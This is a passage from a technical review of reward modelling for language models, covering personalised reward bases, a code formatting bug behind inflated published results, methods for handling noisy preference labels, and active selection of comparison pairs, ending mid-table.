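V₁ measures how much the loss varies across one rater's comparisons, and V₂ measures how much the average loss varies across raters. More labels per rater reduce only the V₁ term, so with a fixed group of raters, some error remains no matter how many labels they give.

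Suppose V₁ is 0.2, V₂ is 0.01 and the budget is 10,000 labels. Using 1,000 raters with 10 labels each, instead of 100 raters with 100 each, halves the bound. Using 10,000 raters with one label each lowers it by another 16%. But learning a basis requires at least two labels per rater, because one label can't show which tastes go together in the same person.

### The gains reported in 2025

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a shared model on three datasets. The table shows pairwise accuracy for people whose labels were not used to train the basis.

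| People | Labels per new person | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes (PersonalLLM) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 workers who compared Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

For the Reddit workers, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training workers gave 150 labels each instead of 100, mostly because the shared model improved.

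The PersonalLLM result is weak evidence about real people. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The test pairs also contrast each user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so few of the comparisons are close.

Barreto and colleagues also simulated their raters, having each one like or dislike 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 10 labels from a new rater, their reward-feature model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. The reward-feature model kept improving slightly beyond 30 labels if it had at least 32 reward features. In a second test, existing reward models served as the raters, and with 50 labels the reward-feature model was usually at least as accurate as the shared model.

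Only Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on live users. They learned the basis from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise or formal answers. Then 28 volunteers made 30 comparisons each. The first 15 determined the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

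This is good evidence that people liked the adapted answers, but weaker evidence that the answers suited them individually. If most volunteers liked more concise answers, for example, making everyone's answers more concise might have worked as well. Showing volunteers some answers adapted to another volunteer's weights would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### An error in the released code

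LoRe's 10-point gain on PRISM is hard to believe with about four labels per person, and a later study found a formatting error that probably explains it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe's released code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the network with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify them from that punctuation alone.

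When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting bug, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They say LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug affected the published results. LoRe's result on PRISM is the most doubtful, because PRISM is the only dataset that both studies used. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not the 98% that Eldagla and colleagues found before the correction, so we can't tell how much of it came from the bug.

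### The same frozen features for every method

Published gains can also come from better features rather than better personalisation. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same 4,096 frozen features from a pretrained reward model. Their own method, PerSPL, has the same low-rank form as LoRe but also learns from unlabelled responses. The table shows accuracy for new people.

| Data | Labels per new person | Pretrained shared model | Retrained shared model | LoRe | PerSPL |
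|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, similar tastes) | 9 | 82.4% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (human ratings, simulated users) | 10 | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries (real workers) | 50 | 64.6% | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 12 | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

LoRe beats the better shared model by 5.0 points for the simulated users of PersonalLLM, 3.8 for the Reddit workers and 0.3 for the Arena users. The Arena results come from only 38 people and 571 test comparisons, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

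Some of these gains may also come from a poorly tuned baseline. The retrained shared model's accuracy on the Reddit and HelpSteer2 data had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs, and its average was no higher than the pretrained model's.

LoRe's advantage is less reliable when each method trains its own network. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) fully trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for each method. For new users, LoRe was less accurate than the shared model by 1.9 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and by 0.5 points on PRISM, but slightly more accurate on the Reddit data.

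### Unlabelled responses and uncertain weights

PerSPL tries to make up for scarce labels by predicting which unlabelled responses a person would like. This is harder because the Bradley-Terry loss allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by any constant, so a rejected response on one prompt can score higher than a preferred response on another.

PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. Scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and of 1 and 0 on another, would both become 0.5 and −0.5. PerSPL then estimates how likely each person is to prefer a response with a given score, labels the responses it is confident about, and retrains on these guesses and the real labels.

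For new people, the full method was only 0.1 to 0.7 points more accurate than the same model trained on labels alone. The labels-only model beat LoRe by 1.0 to 1.9 points in the HelpSteer2 and Reddit settings where the two can be compared. Since these two models have the same form, differences in training settings probably matter more here than the unlabelled responses.

Lee and colleagues instead keep track of how uncertain each person's weights are. Their method, variational reward factorisation, represents a person by a normal distribution instead of a single point. Each labelled comparison narrows the distribution, and its distance from a set of shared distributions determines the weights. The predicted probability that the person prefers response A to B is

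logistic(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8))

where μ is the weighted average of the basis reward gaps and σ² is their weighted variance. If all of a person's weight is on one basis reward with a gap of 2, the prediction is 88%. If the weight is split equally between two basis rewards with gaps of 4 and 0, the average gap is still 2, but σ² is 4 and the prediction falls to 78%. The model is less confident when the tastes that might describe a person point to different choices.

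On PRISM, this reduced the expected calibration error from 8.4 percentage points for the shared model to 2.7. Accuracy for new users rose much less, from 60.2% to 61.6%. Calibration didn't improve for the Reddit workers when there were 150 labels per training worker.

### When the personal weights add nothing

A personalised model can beat a separately trained shared model because it has a better basis, even if the personal weights are useless. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each person's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, with a separate penalty on each part. After fitting, they set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy changes.

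The test used 200 people from Community Alignment, the five-country dataset in which annotators gave their own opinions. They had a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference, and neither did removing the penalty on the deviations. The deviations also gave no reliable gain on PRISM.

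Fitting a deviation from the population average to a new person's comparisons did not improve accuracy either. With five comparisons, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even with as many as 50 it gave no improvement. For people who had not contributed to the population average, that average was still 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, so most of the benefit came from learning what these people had in common.

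The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong. In a simulation with 60 users who often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices and a single shared reward predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposing tastes in PRISM's features, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the features don't capture.

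These results seem to conflict with the gains for Reddit workers. Someone who compares hundreds of summaries may develop steady habits, such as favouring longer summaries, which are easier to learn than opinions on many different topics. Alternatively, the shared model may have been too weak a baseline. If better tuning raised its accuracy by 3 points over the pretrained model, as happened on Community Alignment, most of LoRe's 3.8-point lead would disappear. Removing the personal deviations from a model fitted to the Reddit data would help settle this.

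### People outside the shared basis

If the basis covers only length and formality, the model predicts 50% for two responses that differ only in humour. For a new user who picks the funnier one 73% of the time, the model's average log loss on such pairs would be 0.11 nats higher than if it predicted 73%. Only a different basis can remove this bias.

The fit can also be misleading. If the funny responses among her 20 comparisons happen to be short, the model will give brevity a large weight. It will then predict that she prefers a short, dry answer to a long, funny one.

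Restrictions on the weights can prevent a model from fitting some people's preferences even when the basis contains the right feature. With one basis reward and no negative weights, LoRe can't represent someone who dislikes what others like. In the simulation with opposing tastes, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 89% for a model that allowed negative weights. With two basis rewards, LoRe also reached 89%, since one can be the reverse of the other.

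Using more basis rewards lets the model fit more people, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 labels per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain from using more than six. Developers also can't easily tell whether any combination of the basis rewards fits a particular person's preferences. If they hold back 10 of someone's 20 comparisons as a test, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 14 points. With so few labels, keeping the weights close to the population average is safer.

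### A written profile instead of comparisons

Text about a person might be an easier way to learn their tastes than comparisons. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) train a small network to rank responses using a language model's internal representations of the request, the response and a profile of the user. They report that the network, without any preference labels, matches personalised reward models fitted to labelled comparisons, including LoRe and PReF.

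That result comes from one dataset, XRec, which is about explaining why a recommended item suits a user. The profile is a ready-made summary of the user, and the network learns to favour responses whose wording overlaps with what the user wrote. Ma and colleagues therefore show that a profile helps predict what someone would write, which may differ from what they would choose. The network also still needs human data, because it is trained on examples of users' writing.

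Shenfeld and colleagues found comparisons more useful than written instructions. PRISM participants had written how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat non-personalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten. But language models simulating the participants labelled the comparisons and picked the winners, so the participants themselves might have disagreed.

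Developers could combine the two by using the profile instead of the population average as the starting point for partial pooling. In the earlier example with τ² = 1, a profile that explained half of the variation between people would reduce the squared error after 20 comparisons from 0.20 to 0.17. With no comparisons, it would reduce the error from 1 to 0.5. Demographic facts alone would probably help much less, since they only weakly predicted the PluriHarms ratings.

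## What does label noise do to a trained reward model, and what repairs it?

Randomly flipped labels shrink the differences between the rewards a model learns, so it needs more labels to reach the same accuracy, but the better response usually still gets the higher reward. When the flips depend on the content of the responses, the model can learn to give the worse response a higher reward, and collecting more of the same labels doesn't fix this. Developers can soften doubtful labels, discard them or adjust the loss to account for them. Identifying the wrong labels is harder and usually requires some labels that developers can trust.

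### When flips reverse the order

If every label has the same flip rate, below one half, the better response still wins most of its recorded comparisons, but the fitted reward gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. With 20% flips, no response can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so the fitted gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however large the true gap. True gaps of 1, 2 and 5 become 0.57, 0.99 and 1.36.

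This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compares directly. Suppose A's true reward is 5 higher than C's, D's is 2 higher than C's, and B's is 2 higher than D's, so A's is 1 higher than B's. People compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D, and 20% of their labels are flipped. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted model scores A 1.36 above C and B 1.97 above C, so it ranks B above A.

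Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate ε differ from pair to pair. If ε is above one half for some kind of pair, most labels on those pairs favour the worse response. Careless annotators who click at random are wrong only half the time, so an ε above one half requires a systematic mistake, such as confusing a confident tone with accuracy.

Much rarer mistakes can still reverse the order if they all favour the same side. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, but a fifth of those people pick the long one by mistake because it looks thorough. The short answer then gets only 44% of the labels. With ten times as many labels, the model would be even more likely to learn the wrong order.

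### Flipping a known share of the labels

Researchers can measure the damage by deliberately flipping some training labels. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped the labels on a random 20% or 40% of the pairs in three datasets and trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each version.

| Training data and test | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
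|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, held-out pairs | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Lost information explains some of these falls. For near-ties, flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect as cutting the dataset to 36% of its size, and flipping 40% has the same effect as cutting it to 4%. If accuracy drops by about one point each time the data is halved, as in Anthropic's learning curve, HH-RLHF accuracy should fall by about 1.5 points with 20% flipped and 4.6 points with 40% flipped. The actual falls were 1.6 and 8.1 points.

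The model trained on Skywork-Reward lost far more, 14 and 23 points. This dataset is carefully curated, so it probably has more pairs with large gaps, where each flip destroys more information. The model may also have memorised the flipped labels.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive how errors on new data depend on the flip rate and the number of labels N. In their model, each prompt has one right answer out of two, and the language model represents the two kinds of prompt as two clusters of directions. Flips pull the average directions of the labelled groups together by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the chance error in those averages falls only as 1/√N. Training works while the remaining difference is larger than the chance error, which requires

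ε ≤ 1/2 − (a constant) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

γ measures how tight the clusters are. When this condition holds and the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is at most of order exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of features. With 512 features and γ = 1, that is about 10⁻¹⁵. With γ = 1/8 it is about 0.5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Ignoring logarithms, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so raising the share of flipped labels, ε, from 20% to 40% multiplies this minimum growth by nine.

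Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements about an AI's wishes. The model stayed accurate at a higher rate of flipped labels on a topic where the average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart than on one where they were 5.1 apart. These tests have one right answer per prompt and use DPO and similar methods rather than a separate reward model. Comparisons between two long answers are unlikely to form such clean clusters.

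Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when flip rates vary between items, with the average rate in place of ε. That can only work if the flips are unrelated to the content. Xu and colleagues tested flips that depend on content. They computed a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length, then flipped the label of every pair whose probability was above 0.8, so the errors affected whole classes of pairs.

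They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO and tested it on clean labels. The table also shows the accuracy we would expect if the model learned the reversed preference on all the affected pairs, assuming such pairs are as common in the test data as in the training data.

| Share flipped | UltraFeedback | Expected if reversed | HH Golden | Expected if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
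| 0% | 68.2% | | 98.9% | |
| 10% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 83.5% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 57.3% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 59.8% |

The measured and expected figures never differ by more than five points. HH Golden is the clearer case because its preferred and rejected responses are so different that the model makes almost no mistakes on clean data. Random flips should barely change how the model ranks such easy pairs, yet accuracy fell almost as far as expected under complete reversal.

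### Which pairs are hard to fit

Wrong labels often contradict patterns the model has learned from other pairs, so they tend to keep a high loss during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several passes and recorded each pair's loss. Most pairs had a low and steady loss. For some of the others, the model's predictions kept contradicting the label, and for the rest they fluctuated around chance. In many of the fluctuating pairs, people also had trouble telling the two responses apart. A reward model trained on only the half of the data with the lowest and steadiest loss led to better chatbot responses than one trained on all of it.

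In an earlier study of the same dataset, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the data in different orders. On about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average reward was higher for the rejected response, even though all ten had trained on the label. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

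The researchers then compared the labels in a separate validation set with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the 500 labels that the ten models supported most strongly, 54% of those with an average gap near zero, and 16% of those that the models opposed most strongly.

The 25% does not estimate how many labels are mistakes, because even a perfect reward model disagrees with many careful labels. GPT-4 may also share the reward models' preferences, since both learned from large amounts of similar text.

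A reward model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can eventually memorise the wrong labels. The developers of Command A, a language model for businesses, found that their reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. They give no figures for the collapse and don't separate the effect of memorising wrong labels from that of memorising correct ones.

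Correct labels can cause overfitting too. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 10% of pairs with the largest average gaps, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose.

### Softening or reversing suspect labels

*Label smoothing* treats each recorded choice as probably right instead of certainly right. The loss for one comparison becomes

−(1 − α) log P(chosen response) − α log P(rejected response)

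With α = 0 this is the standard loss, and with α = 1 it reverses the label. With α = 0.5 it pushes the two scores towards a tie.

Label flips shrink the fitted reward gap, and label smoothing shrinks it further. Suppose the true gap is 2 and 30% of labels flip at random. The better response then wins 65% of recorded labels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.63. Smoothing with α = 0.3 reduces the fitted gap to 0.24. Smoothing does lower variance, because it prevents any single label from pushing a fitted gap towards infinity.

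Wang and colleagues also tried reversing suspect labels. A reward model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest average reward gaps across the ten models did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels made them useful. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the group smoothed each pair's label by a different amount, using the logistic function of its average reward gap as the training target. The choice of "That's a tough one" had an average gap of −5.86, so its new target is a 0.3% chance of being the preferred response. A pair with a gap near zero gets a target of about 50%.

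The new model therefore learns to imitate the average of the old ones. Averaging reduces variance by removing errors that differ between the ten models, but it leaves the errors that all ten learned from the same labels. If most labellers mistook length for quality, the ensemble would wrongly change the careful labels that disagreed with the majority.

### Filtering with a second model

A model that discards labels that contradict its predictions can reinforce its own mistakes in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its predictions, and the other model trains on them. With an estimated flip rate of 20%, each model passes on 80% of the batch. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

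The table averages the five tests from the earlier table. Loss correction here uses a single flip rate for all pairs.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Loss correction | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Filtering by a second model | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

Filtering did best at every flip rate, including with the original labels. But with 40% flips, it raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source by only 1.1 points for HH-RLHF and 1.5 for UltraFeedback. The gains were larger on RewardBench, at 5.6 to 9.9 points. The added flips were also random, so each model had a majority of correct labels to learn from. If the labels on a whole class of pairs were wrong, both models would probably learn the same error and fail to filter out those pairs.

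Filtering also has a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. The reward model learns how much better one response is than another from how often people prefer the worse one, so a filter that discards those labels as noise will make the model overconfident. Filtering also removes the views of people with unusual tastes, because their labels look the same as mistakes.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

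Instead of discarding labels, Xu and colleagues include the flips in the model of how people choose. Their loss for one comparison is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and ε is the estimated flip rate for that pair. A small logistic regression predicts ε from features such as the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is and the current reward gap. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

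With 40% of UltraFeedback pairs flipped, the method was right on 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for standard DPO. On HH Golden it was right on 98.8%, compared with 58.6% for DPO. Loss correction with a single flip rate scored 47.7% on UltraFeedback, slightly worse than guessing, because no single rate below one half can correct a class of pairs whose labels are all reversed.

The test strongly favoured the method, however, because the regression's only input was response length, which was also the main cause of the flips. The correlation between average length and the estimated flip rate was 0.95. With the original UltraFeedback labels, where the cause of the errors is unknown, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%. But a language model judge preferred the method's responses to the starting model's 66.9% of the time, almost the same as for standard DPO (67.0%).

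If people's choices between long answers keep contradicting what the model learned from short ones, the labels may be wrong, or people may want something different from long answers. Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to tell which explanation is right, and better features can't solve this problem.

### Correcting the loss with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the flip rates. The method applies to ratings of single responses, such as a like or dislike, rather than to comparisons. Each response has a true label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) and its own two flip rates. The rate μ is the chance that a rater marks the response bad if it is good, and ν is the chance that a rater marks it good if it is bad.

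Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the ordinary losses for labels of 1 and 0. We want corrected losses c₁ and c₀ that equal the clean loss on average, whatever the true label. If the true label is 1, people record 1 with probability 1 − μ and 0 with probability μ, so

(1 − μ)c₁ + μc₀ = ℓ₁

If the true label is 0, the same reasoning gives

νc₁ + (1 − ν)c₀ = ℓ₀

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtract. The c₀ terms cancel, which leaves

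c₁ = ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

and by symmetry

c₀ = ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

With flip rates of 0.3 each way, the denominator is 0.4, so c₁ = 1.75ℓ₁ − 0.75ℓ₀. For a good response, 70% of labels contribute 1.75ℓ₁ − 0.75ℓ₀ and 30% contribute 1.75ℓ₀ − 0.75ℓ₁. The average is (1.225 − 0.225)ℓ₁ + (0.525 − 0.525)ℓ₀ = ℓ₁, which is the clean loss. The correction removes the bias, provided the flip rates are right and add up to less than 1.

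The correction also increases the variance of the loss. Switching the recorded label from 0 to 1 changes the ordinary loss by ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and the corrected loss by 2.5 times as much, so on the same labels, the variance due to random flips is 2.5² = 6.25 times as large.

| Flip rate each way | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the opposite label | Variance compared with the uncorrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
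| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 times |

The same algebra applies to comparisons with a single flip rate. It helps explain why loss correction didn't beat the standard loss at 40% random flips in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Random flips mostly preserve the order of the responses, so correcting for them has little effect on accuracy but still increases variance.

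The negative weight also means the corrected loss for a single label has no lower bound, unlike the ordinary log-loss, which can't go below zero. As the model becomes certain of that label, ℓ₀ goes to infinity, so −0.75ℓ₀ goes to minus infinity. The next table compares how strongly one label for A widens A's lead over B under different losses, with a flip rate of 30%.

| Loss | Model already gives A an 88% chance | Model gives A a 12% chance |
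|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Flips included in the choice model (Xu and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Corrected as above | 0.87 | 1.63 |

The last two losses lead to the correct gap with enough labels and the right flip rate. But the corrected loss relies on large pushes in opposite directions cancelling out. A flexible model that sees each response once could follow every push, so it needs early stopping or a weight penalty.

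### Does CleanRM work?

Pan and colleagues train a second small network to predict the flip rates μ and ν from the response. They use the predicted rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. They then use *optimal transport* to match these estimates with the clean labels so that the total difference between matched labels and responses is as small as possible. Training adjusts the flip rates to reduce this total, so the corrected labels come to resemble the clean labels on similar responses.

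In the tests, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the response. The table shows R² on clean test labels. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
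| Best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate flip rates for each response account for most of the improvement over the uncorrected model. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, for instance, the lowest mean absolute error was 0.076, compared with 0.163 for CleanRM. CleanRM therefore seems to make fewer large errors but more moderate ones.

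A small set of clean labels may be enough. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the original training labels. However, the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the clean labels alone, so it can't show how much the noisy 95% added. Another limitation is that the label flips were simulated using scores from a reward model trained on the same data, and real errors may be harder to predict from the response.

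The method also assumes that every response has one true label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies to someone who needs support, one practical and one empathetic, and count a preference for the empathetic reply as a possible flipped label. If 40% of people really prefer that reply, correcting their labels replaces their preference with that of whoever supplied the clean set.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

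Suppose a careful label costs $1 and a cheap one costs $0.10. If the only errors in the cheap labels are random flips at rate e, each cheap label carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a careful one on a near-tie. Cheap labels are the better buy when (1 − 2e)² is above 0.1, or when e is below 34%. This holds for any budget, so there would be no reason to mix the two kinds.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that the best choice depends on the budget. They trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no classification tasks, first on cheap labels from a much smaller language model and then on correct labels. They assumed the hypothetical prices above. Their results, averaged over five tasks, fell into three regimes.

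- *Up to $64:* spend everything on cheap labels.
- *From $256 to $512:* buy both kinds.
- *From $1,024:* spend everything on correct labels.

The next table gives the best accuracy at similar budgets, averaged over three of the tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

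At $257, a 90% share means about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money roughly in half. The best mix probably changes because the small model gets some kinds of question consistently wrong. Once the larger model has learned what it can from the cheap labels, more of them only repeat the same errors, which correct labels can fix. When the cheap labels came from a larger model and were more accurate, there was a less distinct range of budgets where mixing helped.

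Command A also trained its reward model in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples relabelled by a group of reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The paper doesn't compare this with training on the smaller set alone, so it shows that the approach is practical but not how much the first stage helped.

Mallen and Belrose's results may not apply directly to human preferences, because their tasks have correct answers that a pretrained model can often already produce. In a test on exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten correct labels, so cheap labels weren't needed. A language model can't determine in advance whether a particular group of users prefers short answers. Preference labels therefore have to supply more of the information, and cheap ones may remain useful at larger budgets.

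## How can each human label be made to teach more?

Developers can get more out of each human label by choosing which pairs people compare, or by recording more than which option they prefer. Both approaches reduce the number of labels needed in simulations, but results with real people are mixed. One selection method did better than random selection on Anthropic's crowdworker data, but none did in robot control. Recording agreement between annotators helped a language reward model, but recording response time did not.

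### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

In *active learning*, developers fit a reward model to the labels they have, use it to choose which pairs people label next, and refit it with the new labels. The simplest rule for choosing pairs is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks those where the model's prediction is closest to 50%. *Disagreement sampling* fits several models to the same labels and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

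A prediction of 50% can mean that the model doesn't know what people prefer, or that it knows people are evenly split. Suppose that two models fit the existing labels equally well. On one pair, they give response A a 95% and a 5% chance of winning. On another, both give it 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only a label on the first pair would help us choose between the models. The *information gain* measures this difference:

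information gain = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of each model's prediction)

Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. The first pair has an information gain of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and the second has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared three selection rules on simulated robot tasks. Information gain worked best overall, then disagreement, then the entropy of the average prediction, a form of uncertainty sampling.

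Estimating information gain requires many plausible models, and training a separate neural network for each is slow. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, trains one network briefly and finds 200 directions that capture how its weights moved. It then represents uncertainty as a normal distribution over positions along those directions and updates the distribution after each label. Drawing another plausible network from this distribution takes almost no extra work. A full run took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for the slowest alternative.

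### The trouble with near-ties

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when the two options are nearly tied, but that is also when people are most likely to guess or to choose based on something irrelevant.

If carelessness flips 20% of labels on near-ties and none on pairs with a reward gap of 2, the information a near-tie label carries about its gap falls from 0.25 units to 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. This is slightly less than the 0.105 units in a clean label on the easier pair.

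Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If 60% of people pick the longer of two equally good responses because it looks more thorough, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 higher. An active learner that selects near-ties would fill its training set with such labels.

### The case for asking about near-ties anyway

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard methods use too many labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Many of these methods come from experimental design, such as *D-optimal design*, which picks pairs that reduce the overall uncertainty about the model's weights. It accounts for how uncertain the difference in reward between two responses is, but not for whether that difference could plausibly be zero.

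Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

(margin of error of the reward gap) − (size of the estimated gap)

A positive value means the confidence interval includes zero, so either response could still be better. In the invented example below, each rule picks a different pair.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
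| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Widest margin of error |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Uncertainty sampling |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Zhao and Jun |

The rule therefore favours near-ties only if the model is still unsure about them. Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. For example, suppose 100 pairs have nothing in common, and 99 have a gap of 1 while one has a gap of 0.1. If a method always reduces the widest margin of error, it labels all the pairs about equally often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get every order right. The new rule stops labelling a pair once its order is clear, so it needs only about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

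Half of those 200 labels go to a single pair, and getting that pair wrong would lower the reward by only 0.1. The saving is so large because the proof counts every wrong order equally. Zhao and Jun defend this goal on the grounds that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one. That is a good reason to learn the order of second- and third-best responses, but not to use half the labels on a gap of 0.1. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no extra errors on near-ties.

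Their main experiment used real crowdworker labels from Anthropic's assistant data. They fitted a linear head to frozen features from Gemma 2 and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the new rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice and four other selection methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The paper reports accuracies only as curves, so it's hard to say how many labels the rule would save.

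Zhao and Jun also used the fitted reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used in place of human judges, tended to score the new rule's picks higher than those of every other method, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The largest gains were over selective sampling, but that comparison was probably unfair. Zhao and Jun represented each pair as the preferred response minus the rejected one, so selective sampling could favour pairs whose labels contradicted the model's predictions, and such pairs are more likely to be mislabelled.

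Plain uncertainty sampling can fail badly. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it kept selecting the hard pairs, in which the two options always differed in much the same way. The resulting labels gave little information about the features that mattered for the easy pairs, and the method did much worse than every other, including random choice.

### Why simulated judges flatter active learning

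The PreferenceEKF robot experiments tested active selection with both simulated and human judges. With simulated judges, five methods each learned from 60 comparisons on 12 control tasks, after eight warm-up comparisons. The table shows how much choosing pairs by information gain instead of at random raised each method's log-likelihood on held-out comparisons, averaged over learning.

| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
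|---|---|---|
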